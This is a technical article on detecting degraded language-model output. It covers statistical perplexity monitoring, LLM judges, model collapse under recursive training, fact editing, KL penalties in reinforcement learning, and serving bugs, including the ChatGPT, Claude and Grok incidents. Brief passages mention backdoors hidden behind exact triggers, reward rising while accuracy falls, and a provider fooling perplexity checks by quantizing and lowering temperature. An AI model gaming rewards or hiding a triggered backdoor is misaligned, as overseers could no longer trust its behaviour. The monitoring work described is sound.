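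The choice of statistic determines which faults the test can detect. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example, corruption in 1% of outputs can separate the two cumulative distributions by at most 0.01. Two healthy batches of 300 differ by more than 0.11 about 5% of the time, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the corruption. Each batch would need about 37,000 samples for a gap of 0.01 to be significant at the 5% level. Counting the scores beyond the clean limits works better for rare corruption.

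Other tests are designed to detect any change in a model, however small, and need much less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests a single token from two services after the same prompt and runs a permutation test on the average log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several tokens tie as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, a healthy model should produce only these tokens, so a token that only one version produces suggests a change. With two tied tokens, 20 draws from the original model would miss one of them about twice in a million attempts. Neither method shows whether the change did any harm, but an operator could use either to decide when to run the full perplexity check.

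### Testing every day

Even a good test raises false alarms if the operator runs it often enough. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but makes small, lasting shifts harder to detect.

A cumulative-sum chart handles this better by adding up evidence from successive batches. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard errors by which the mean log-perplexity of batch $t$ exceeds the clean mean. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$ and updates after each batch:

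$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing is wrong. A common choice is $k = 0.5$ with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 5. In the illustrative example, the corruption shifts each batch by about 1.3 standard errors, so the sum grows by 0.8 per batch on average and passes 5 after about seven batches. If the batch means follow a normal curve, a healthy model triggers a false alarm about once in 900 batches. Detecting falling perplexity requires a second chart with the sign of $z_t$ reversed. Running both charts roughly doubles the false alarms.

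The baseline has to be much larger than the daily batches. If the operator estimates the clean mean from 300 samples, the estimate has the same standard error as each day's mean. An estimate one standard error too low would make every healthy batch look one standard error too high, and the chart would raise a false alarm after about ten days. A baseline of 30,000 samples cuts the estimate's standard error tenfold.

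A chart of averages is no use for detecting corruption that affects one output in 10,000, because the expected shift is far below the allowance. The operator can still keep a running count of outputs beyond the limits, but at 300 samples a day, it would take 100 days to have a 95% chance of drawing even one corrupt output.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour with fewer samples. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst responses, creates variations of them and repeats the process. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers used the method to study repetition and excessively long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

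The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often users will see a failure. The search also relies on responses getting worse gradually, so it would probably have nothing to guide it toward a backdoor that has no effect until an exact trigger appears.

### When most alarms are false

If corruption is rare, most flagged outputs will be healthy, even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose one output in 10,000 is corrupt, and the detector flags 95% of corrupt outputs and 0.5% of healthy ones. In 100,000 outputs, it will flag about 10 corrupt ones and 500 healthy ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

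A second check, such as a repetition count or a rerun on a clean copy, can make flags much more reliable. If it cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.01% without missing any corrupt outputs, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Because many flags are false, a single flag is weak grounds for shutting down a model automatically, but it is a good reason to read the output.

### Confirming what the monitor flags

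People can read a few dozen flagged outputs, and operators can use another language model to judge larger numbers. The judge should label gibberish and loops separately from wrong answers, because a readable answer with an arithmetic mistake is not evidence of degeneration.

*Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a written rubric that counts a response as looping if it repeats a sentence, line, formula step or other unit at least about eight times in a row, or if the stuck stretch runs for at least about 1,000 characters. The copies may differ by a number or a word or two, and a list that counts upward without end is a loop. A table that covers distinct cases and then stops is not, and neither is solving a problem again in different words, however unproductive.

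The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label each wrong answer twice, without telling it which model wrote the answer. On one set of maths problems, the two passes agreed on 93.6% of answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.87. The researchers then read every answer on which the passes disagreed, along with other doubtful cases. They labelled only wrong answers, but a monitor should label every flagged output, since a model can loop after reaching the right answer.

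*J-Zero* (2026) defines degenerate output more broadly. As well as loops, its judge looks for empty answers, prompts copied back instead of answered, leaked formatting and text that breaks off mid-sentence. The judge flags degeneration in each answer separately from choosing the better one. The researchers also instruct it to ignore a marker that shows where they shortened the text for display. A monitor that cuts outputs to a fixed length needs a similar instruction, or its judge may mistake every cut for a fault.

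Some failures can be detected without a judge. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) uses simple rules to find incoherent text and loops, and uses a judge only for factual and reasoning errors. This saves money, but the rule for loops flags any text in which a three-word or three-token sequence occurs at least five times, which would probably include many long, healthy reports.

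Kaplan's judge rates answers on a seven-point scale and separately marks any that run off topic as "derailed". It marked none of the clean Qwen model's responses but 7.3% of one set from the clean Llama model, so its flags need a clean baseline, just as perplexity does. Kaplan also found one looping response with a perplexity of 1.151, against 1.239 for the clean answer it replaced. A minimum perplexity high enough to catch that loop might also flag many good answers, so outputs with high repetition counts should also go to the judge.

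More samples may help more than a better judge. When Kaplan's judge rated the same response twice, the difference between the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. When it rated two different responses from the same clean model to the same prompt, the standard deviation was 0.94. Kaplan calculates that 220 prompts give a margin of error of ±0.11 points, and that ±0.05 would take about 1,100.

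The wording of a judge's instructions can also influence its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program that saw the rubric but not the answer could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance. An operator can test for this by giving the judge a mix of flagged, clean and deliberately corrupted outputs without saying which is which. People should also read some outputs that neither the monitor nor the judge flagged. If they read 300 chosen at random and find no corruption, they can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 1% of the unflagged outputs.

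## Following a model through retraining, editing and reinforcement learning

To track a model as it changes, the operator keeps the first clean version frozen as a reference. Each later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) generates text using the same prompts and sampling settings, and the frozen version computes the perplexity of that text. Any lasting shift in perplexity therefore comes from the checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss a slow drift, because each change might fall within normal variation.

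Held-out perplexity is measured by having each checkpoint score the same human text, rather than by scoring the text the checkpoint generates. The two measurements can move in opposite directions, as they did in the best-known experiment on retraining.

### Training a model on its own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its held-out perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, using beam search with five candidates. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it, had that model generate another dataset, and so on for nine generations. One version used no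 original data after the first round, while the other mixed in a random 10% of it each time. They ran each version five times.

Held-out perplexity rose in both versions, but only slightly when the models kept seeing some original data. For models that saw none, the paper gives the increase as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. The second reading fits better because perplexity started at 34.

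The researchers also used the first fine-tuned model to score every sequence that each generation produced. Over the generations, more and more sequences had low perplexities, but the distribution also grew a much longer tail of high perplexities, from text that the first model would almost never produce.

Their example outputs suggest how both can happen. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Such a list is easy to predict once it has started, but its subject is very improbable after a passage on churches.

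Because the outputs contained many repeated phrases, Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition during generation. Perplexity was roughly double that of the original runs, and the later models did even worse. Their outputs still shifted towards sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, so repetition wasn't the whole cause.

An average can hide this pattern completely. Suppose all of a clean model's outputs have a perplexity of 10. Several generations later, 90% have a perplexity of 7 and the other 10% have a perplexity of 248. The mean log-perplexity is

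$$0.9 \ln 7 + 0.1 \ln 248 = 2.30$$

which again corresponds to a perplexity of 10. The median has fallen to 7, however, and the 95th percentile has risen to 248. An operator who follows a series of checkpoints should therefore plot several quantiles of the scores.

### Why rare text disappears

Part of the effect comes from sampling alone. If a model produces some kind of text once in 10,000 outputs, a dataset of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of it ($0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.37$). A successor that learns only from a dataset with none of it, and reproduces that dataset's frequencies exactly, will never produce it. Each generation loses more kinds of text this way and recovers none. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simplified setting the process must end with a single outcome repeated forever, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals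 its original probability.

The decoding method adds to the loss. Beam search favors highly probable text, so even the first artificial dataset was more predictable than an ordinary sample from the same model. The right baseline for later generations is therefore the first model's beam-search output, because the first generation would already look collapsed if compared with human text.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) measured how much the decoding method matters. They trained GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia articles for nine generations, using a different decoding method in each series. The table shows the change from generation 0 to generation 9. Diversity is a score out of 100 that falls as phrases repeat within a text, and human text scored 88.8.

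| Decoding | GPT-2 held-out perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 held-out perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 to 78.1 | 16.8 to 10.9 | 13.4 to 88.9 | 6.8 to 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 to 44.6 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 13.4 to 23.7 | 83.0 to 24.4 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 29.3 to 49.0 | 92.3 to 86.7 | 13.4 to 21.8 | 87.4 to 47.4 |
| Full distribution | 29.3 to 58.6 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 13.4 to 14.8 | 90.8 to 91.6 |

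Beam search did by far the most damage. Drayson and colleagues call the resulting collapse unrealistic, since developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, and exclude the method from their later experiments. SmolLM2 hardly deteriorated with sampling from the full distribution.

After retraining, GPT-2 failed in two ways, depending on how its text was sampled. At a temperature of 0.9, the text became repetitive, which would probably lower its perplexity. With sampling from the full distribution, the text became more varied than human text and stopped resembling it, and its MAUVE score fell from 0.90 to 0.07. That change would probably raise perplexity. Drayson and colleagues didn't measure output perplexity, but their results suggest that an operator can't assume retraining will always move it in the same direction.

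Truncation and low temperatures also affect the tail of high perplexities. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Wikipedia articles and used Llama2-7B to score both its continuations and the original text, counting only the positions that the model had generated. Depending on the sampling settings, the generated text had a shorter or narrower tail than the original. This is compatible with the long tail that Shumailov and colleagues found, because repeated training can add new errors even though one round of cautious sampling removes unusual text.

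### Replies to the collapse result

The harshest version of the original experiment used no human text after the first round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared two setups, one in which each generation's new data replace the old data and one in which they are added to the old data. In its mathematical analysis, test error keeps growing with the number of generations when the data are replaced, but soon levels off when they accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues likewise prove, for a simplified model, that even a small share of clean data eventually lets the error fall again, though a smaller share means a longer plateau first. This is consistent with the OPT experiment, where the damage was much milder with 10% original data.

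Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "model collapse". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reviewed 28 earlier publications and found eight. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes several of them. Under the strictest, any increase in error from training on synthetic data counts as collapse. Others require a rapid and critical loss of performance, the disappearance of rare text, or the appearance of text with no basis in the real data. Held-out perplexity measures error directly, but it may barely change when rare text disappears. A claim that a model has or hasn't collapsed is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measurement used.

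### Tracking collapse without a scoring model

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tracks this kind of decline using only the text. The method estimates the entropy rate, the average amount of new information per word, from how much each passage repeats earlier ones. At each position $i$, the software finds the length $\Lambda_i$ of the shortest sequence starting there that has not already appeared. In "the cat sat on the cat mat", the second "the" has a length of 3, because "the" and "the cat" have appeared before but "the cat mat" has not. For a text of $n$ words, the estimate is

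$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

so longer repeats give a lower entropy rate.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own documents for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents on 40 topics, and half of them became training data for the next. When Mitchell chose that half at random, the entropy rate fell to 0.79 bits per word by the sixth generation. At that rate, a sequence in a 1,500-word text has to be about 13 words long, on average, before it is new to the text. When Mitchell instead kept the documents with the highest entropy rates, the final rate was 1.43 bits per word, which corresponds to about 7 words, and the outputs contained 42% more distinct three-word sequences.

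Selecting documents by the model's own uncertainty worked much less well. After one round of fine-tuning, the standard deviation of that uncertainty across documents fell from 2.17 to 0.13, leaving little variation to rank them by. An outside scorer, GPT-2, ranked the three sets of final outputs in the same order as the entropy rate did, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The entropy rate also has serious limits as a monitor. Mitchell tested it on documents that a model had rephrased repeatedly. The average entropy rate fell along with the model's own uncertainty, but within a generation, the two measures' rankings of the documents were almost unrelated. The entropy rate could therefore be used to detect change in the collection, but not to identify which documents had deteriorated.

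*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason why rephrasing is difficult. Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times, feeding each output back in. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable token, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Neither sentence contains any repetition, so the cycle is visible only across outputs. With random sampling, the models produced many more distinct sentences, and Geng and colleagues conclude that repeated rephrasing can either raise or lower diversity.

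The entropy rate estimate is too high for short texts, so Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter ones. Most chatbot answers are too short to measure this way. Random gibberish would also get a high entropy rate because it rarely repeats. Preserving variety didn't prevent a drop in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, which fell from 72.9% to about 65% whichever way Mitchell chose the training documents.

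### Damage from editing facts

Developers can also edit a model, which means altering selected weights to replace one fact without retraining the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an editing method called ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this single edit, the model could no longer write coherent text.

Yang and colleagues used held-out perplexity to find models that had collapsed after editing. They measured each edited model's perplexity on the same human-written sentences, taken from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and counted a score above 1,000 as a collapse. This method doesn't require generating text, and 50 sentences were enough to screen thousands of edits. To check that perplexity tracked real damage, they made 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000,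 and tested them on standard tasks. Versions with higher perplexity generally performed worse.

Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2-XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to about 184,000. The researchers then applied, one after another, the 107 edits that had caused these collapses. Nearly every combination of model and editing method collapsed within 60 edits. The MEMIT method avoided collapse on GPT-2-XL, largely because only 23 of the 107 edits took effect.

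But a threshold of 1,000 catches only the worst damage. The table shows Llama2-7b after 107 ordinary edits with each of four methods. PIQA is a two-choice test, so guessing gives 50%. Natural Questions requires short factual answers.

| Editing method | Held-out perplexity | PIQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.3 | 78.5% | 18.6% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 1.2% |
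| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0.0% |

With MEMIT, the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer the factual questions when its perplexity was a tenth of the threshold. Comparing that perplexity with the unedited model's 37.3 would have revealed the problem.

Editing researchers also check the model's output, usually with a "fluency" score based on the entropy of its two- and three-word sequences. This score falls when text repeats, but it can miss gibberish that doesn't. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a collapsed GPT-2-XL with a held-out perplexity of 6,275 scored 612 for fluency, while a version that still worked scored 643. Scoring the same outputs with the unedited model as well would be useful, because it could detect gibberish with few repeats.

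Later methods can make many more edits, but results depend on the model. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) made 15,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but stopped at 5,000 for Qwen2.5, which collapsed severely beyond that. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods equivalent to making all the edits at once kept language understanding stable after 10,000 edits, while another group could still deteriorate after several thousand.

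*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) proposes an editing method and tests it over roughly 20,000 successive edits. Llama3-8B scored 620 for fluency with this method and 596 with the best competing one, but the collapsed GPT-2-XL scored 612, so such a score does little to rule out collapse. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a design better suited to a perplexity monitor. It generates 64-token continuations of the same 100 prompts before editing and after batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits, although it too measures only the fluency of those continuations.

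### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a comparison with a clean copy as part of the training itself. The model $\pi$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $r$, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy from before training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence derived earlier. Developers who use the penalty therefore get a running measure of how far the model has moved, at no extra cost.

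Successful learning also raises the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. If training makes it always answer correctly without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers, each of those answers becomes four times as likely. Every log-ratio is then ln 4, so the KL divergence is 1.39 nats per answer, the lowest possible for a model that is always right.

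Now suppose the model instead learns to always give the same correct answer, which has a negative log-probability of 50 nats under the reference model. The KL divergence is then 50 nats, although the reward is the same. If the reference model's own answers average 60 nats, the repeated answer also looks unusually predictable. Output perplexity would fall while the KL divergence rose, so both are worth recording.

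Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) observed a milder form of this narrowing in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained models on maths problems and found that the perplexity of each checkpoint's answers, measured with the original model, fell steadily during training. The original model's answers had rising perplexity when measured with the checkpoints, even when those answers were correct. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

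*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar shift in a smaller sample. For two competition problems, the trained model's answers fell in the low-perplexity part of the original model's distribution. Low output perplexity can therefore be a normal result of this kind of training.

The usual penalty does little to prevent narrowing because, as the earlier derivation showed, text that a model has stopped writing contributes almost nothing to the divergence. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tested a weak penalty and found similar accuracy on one attempt but much lower coverage over 128 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the divergence, so that it penalised the model for giving low probability to the original model's answers, and trained only on problems that the model's most probable answer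 got wrong. Coverage on the same benchmark rose to 71.7%, with single-attempt accuracy of 30.4%. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the reversed penalty contributed.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that limits on entropy loss or KL divergence, such as a stronger penalty, can also restrict how much the reward improves. A rising reward does not prove that a large KL divergence is harmless. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

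### What failed training runs logged

A KL chart is useful only if the operator knows what the model is being compared with. Many training programs also log the divergence from the model as it was when it generated the current batch. This divergence can stay tiny even as the model drifts far from its starting point. For example, if the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 moves by 0.01 at each step, the divergence between consecutive steps is 0.00005 nats. After 700 steps in the same direction, the divergence from the starting point is 24.5 nats.

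*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a training failure that recent-batch KL did not reveal. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the KL estimates stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps. The reward later fell to almost zero. The program that generated the answers and the one that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and the KL calculation used only the training program's probabilities. In a similar run that used the generating program's probabilities for the older model, the KL estimates rose noticeably. When the researchers made the two programs match exactly, the reward stayed at around 0.93.

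Other failures were more abrupt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, describe four runs with Qwen3-14B-Base that learned steadily until the size of the training updates exploded. *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch*, slides based on that work, lists a simultaneous jump in update size and the training program's perplexity as a warning sign. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) logged excessively high perplexity, entropy and update sizes while training a model to write code for graphics chips. Filtering out badly mismatched samples brought all three under control but did not raise the model's best performance, so normal readings didn't mean the model was still learning.

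Averages may not show the start of such a failure. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token was often enough to ruin a response. The generating program might give that token a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001. The developers therefore counted the responses with at least one token whose two probabilities differed by more than 0.4, and this count rose together with entropy and update size.

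Entropy, and with it a model's perplexity on its own samples, can rise or fall when training fails. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found both collapses and surges in entropy in models that use only some of their weights for each token. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse in the runs it examined. The researchers then estimated how much each token's update would change entropy. Suppressing the updates that would raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those that would lower it most made the reward collapse sooner.

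## Faults in the software that serves a model

A model can start writing bad text even when its weights haven't changed. The software that serves it carries out the calculations, draws the tokens and sends each request to a suitable machine, and a mistake in any of these steps can corrupt the output.

### How sound weights produce bad text

Sampling code can pick the wrong token from correct probabilities, as happened with the rounding error in diffusion models. A bug could also drop the most probable token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and two worse words 0.02 and 0.01. If the software drops "Paris" and rescales the rest, it will pick one of the worse words every time. This does little harm where several words would fit equally well, so a reply may read normally apart from an occasional bizarre word.

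Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits than the developer released, to save memory and computation. The output usually stays readable, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B answered some programming prompts with nonsense, such as the word "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

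Errors can also come from the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Every later token depends on this cache, so one bad entry can affect the rest of the reply. In the speech models that Kim and colleagues tested, discarding a single entry led to gibberish. Finally, a router can send a request to a server with the wrong settings.

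Scoring a model's output with its own probabilities can reveal a faulty sampler, because those probabilities are correct. But if the software calculates the probabilities incorrectly, it may record a high probability for a token that the model should almost never produce. The perplexity could then look normal, and the operator would need a second implementation to compute the correct value.

### Three public incidents

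On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical replies. Developers described nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). In *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI attributed the problem to a bug introduced by an optimization. On certain configurations of graphics chips, low-level programs that run the model's calculations gave incorrect results, so the model produced slightly wrong numbers for its tokens.

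At 23:40 UTC, OpenAI announced that it was investigating. It identified the problem seven minutes later and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after the announcement. (Gizmodo reported that the problem ended about nine hours later.) OpenAI did not explain why its checks had missed the bug.

Anthropic took much longer to find its faults. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but the company had trouble distinguishing their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month.

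The first fault, a routing error, began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms by 16 September.

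The stray foreign characters had a different cause. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so some users who wrote in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

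The token-selection error had a longer history. Anthropic's models compute probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, operations sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token dropped out of consideration. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the top-k tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It also reversed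 the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, switched to an exact top-k method, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It marked the problem as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

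The cause of the Grok incident remains unknown. From 19 August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot received strings of unrelated words. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) quotes one that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". The news site TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) says xAI called the fault a "rare temporary generation glitch", but that statement came from the Grok account on X. Gizmodo points out that a chatbot's explanation of its own malfunction is worth little.

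xAI did not answer a request for comment, according to Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. The fault seemed to affect only Grok's own website, and starting a new session often cleared it. This would fit a problem on some of the servers, but it doesn't rule out a faulty model. The status page showed no incident at all, and the reports don't give an end date or explain why xAI's checks missed the problem.

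None of the three companies published perplexity scores for the affected replies, so it is unclear whether a perplexity alarm would have gone off.

### Rescoring replies with a trusted implementation

A provider can check its service by scoring the replies it sent to users with a separate implementation of the same weights, on hardware and software it trusts. The trusted implementation reads the prompt and finished reply together, computes the probability of every token in a single pass, and checks whether the sampler's top-k and top-p limits should have allowed each one. Because the weights are the same, any large disagreement comes from the software or its settings.

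Consider a 500-token reply in which each token has an average surprisal of 0.5 nats. This is about what Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The total is 250 nats and the perplexity is 1.65. Now suppose the serving software replaces one ordinary token with a Thai word that the trusted implementation gives a probability of one in a million, or 13.8 nats. If the model recovers and the other tokens keep the same surprisal, the average becomes

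$$\frac{499 \times 0.5 + 13.8}{500} = 0.527 \text{ nats}$$

and the perplexity rises to only 1.69. The standard deviation for single tokens in the same measurements was 0.92 nats, so even if tokens varied independently, the average over 500 would have a standard error of 0.04. The shift of 0.027 is smaller than that. But the Thai word alone has about 28 times the surprisal of an average token, so a check of individual tokens would find it immediately.

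Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling bug that ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and chose at random from the 32 most likely. The average surprisal hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.51 nats. However, the share of tokens that the sampler should have excluded rose from 0.04% to 0.91%. (The averages omit these tokens, which have a probability of zero after truncation. Scoring without truncation would have given them a finite surprisal and raised the average more.)

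One excluded token is weak evidence, because tiny numerical differences can push a token just across a cut-off. If 0.04% of the tokens in healthy replies were excluded ones, 18% of healthy 500-token replies would contain at least one. The operator should also look at each excluded token's probability before truncation, because a token just outside the cut-off may still be quite plausible, unlike the Thai word.

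### Repeating the random draw

The check becomes much stricter if the operator also knows the random seed. Many serving programs use the Gumbel-max trick described earlier. With the same seed, the trusted implementation can recreate its random noise and work out which token the software should have picked. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the served token fell short:

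$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. The trusted implementation picks $\hat t$, and the user received $t^*$. If they match, the gap is 0. Suppose the trusted implementation picks "large", which scores 2.4 with its noise included, and the user received "big", which scores 2.3. A small numerical difference could explain this gap of 0.1, but a gap of 8 would almost certainly mean an error.

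The researchers measured detection rates by comparing faulty configurations with a pool of healthy ones on different hardware. The table gives Token-DiFR's AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
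| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change is hard to detect this way because nearly every token stays the same. Average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, did detect it, since a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Average surprisal also works without a seed, though it needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, such as quantization. A dishonest provider can defeat it by running a 4-bit model and lowering the temperature until the average matches, but this did not defeat Token-DiFR.

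Averaging the gaps can also hide a rare bug. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average did not reveal a bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the researchers set all but the largest 0.01% of gaps to zero, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed copies of the model's internal activations. This method detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 from only two tokens, but the provider has to record extra data during generation. It can't detect sampling errors, because the activations can be correct for a token that the software should not have picked.

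Rescoring 10,000 tokens would cost a few cents, at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues give as a typical cost of generation. Rescoring requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers have released them.

### Harmless numerical differences

Two correct implementations rarely give exactly the same probabilities, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations affects the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 − 1,000 + 0.1 as 0.1. But if it adds 1,000 and 0.1 first, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though the software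 always took the most probable token.

These differences can be as large as the effects of a real fault. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights under vLLM, although the 4-bit model produced almost five times as many excluded tokens. An operator therefore has to decide how much variation is acceptable and set the limits from healthy runs on all the hardware they use. A simpler option is to measure the gap caused by a small known change, such as an 8-bit cache, and treat any larger gap as a fault.

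Even a clear difference from the reference may be harmless. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to 0, so the software should always choose the most probable token and no seed is needed. Two companies' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template, which probably explained much of their difference. A check at temperature 0 also cannot detect errors in the random draw.

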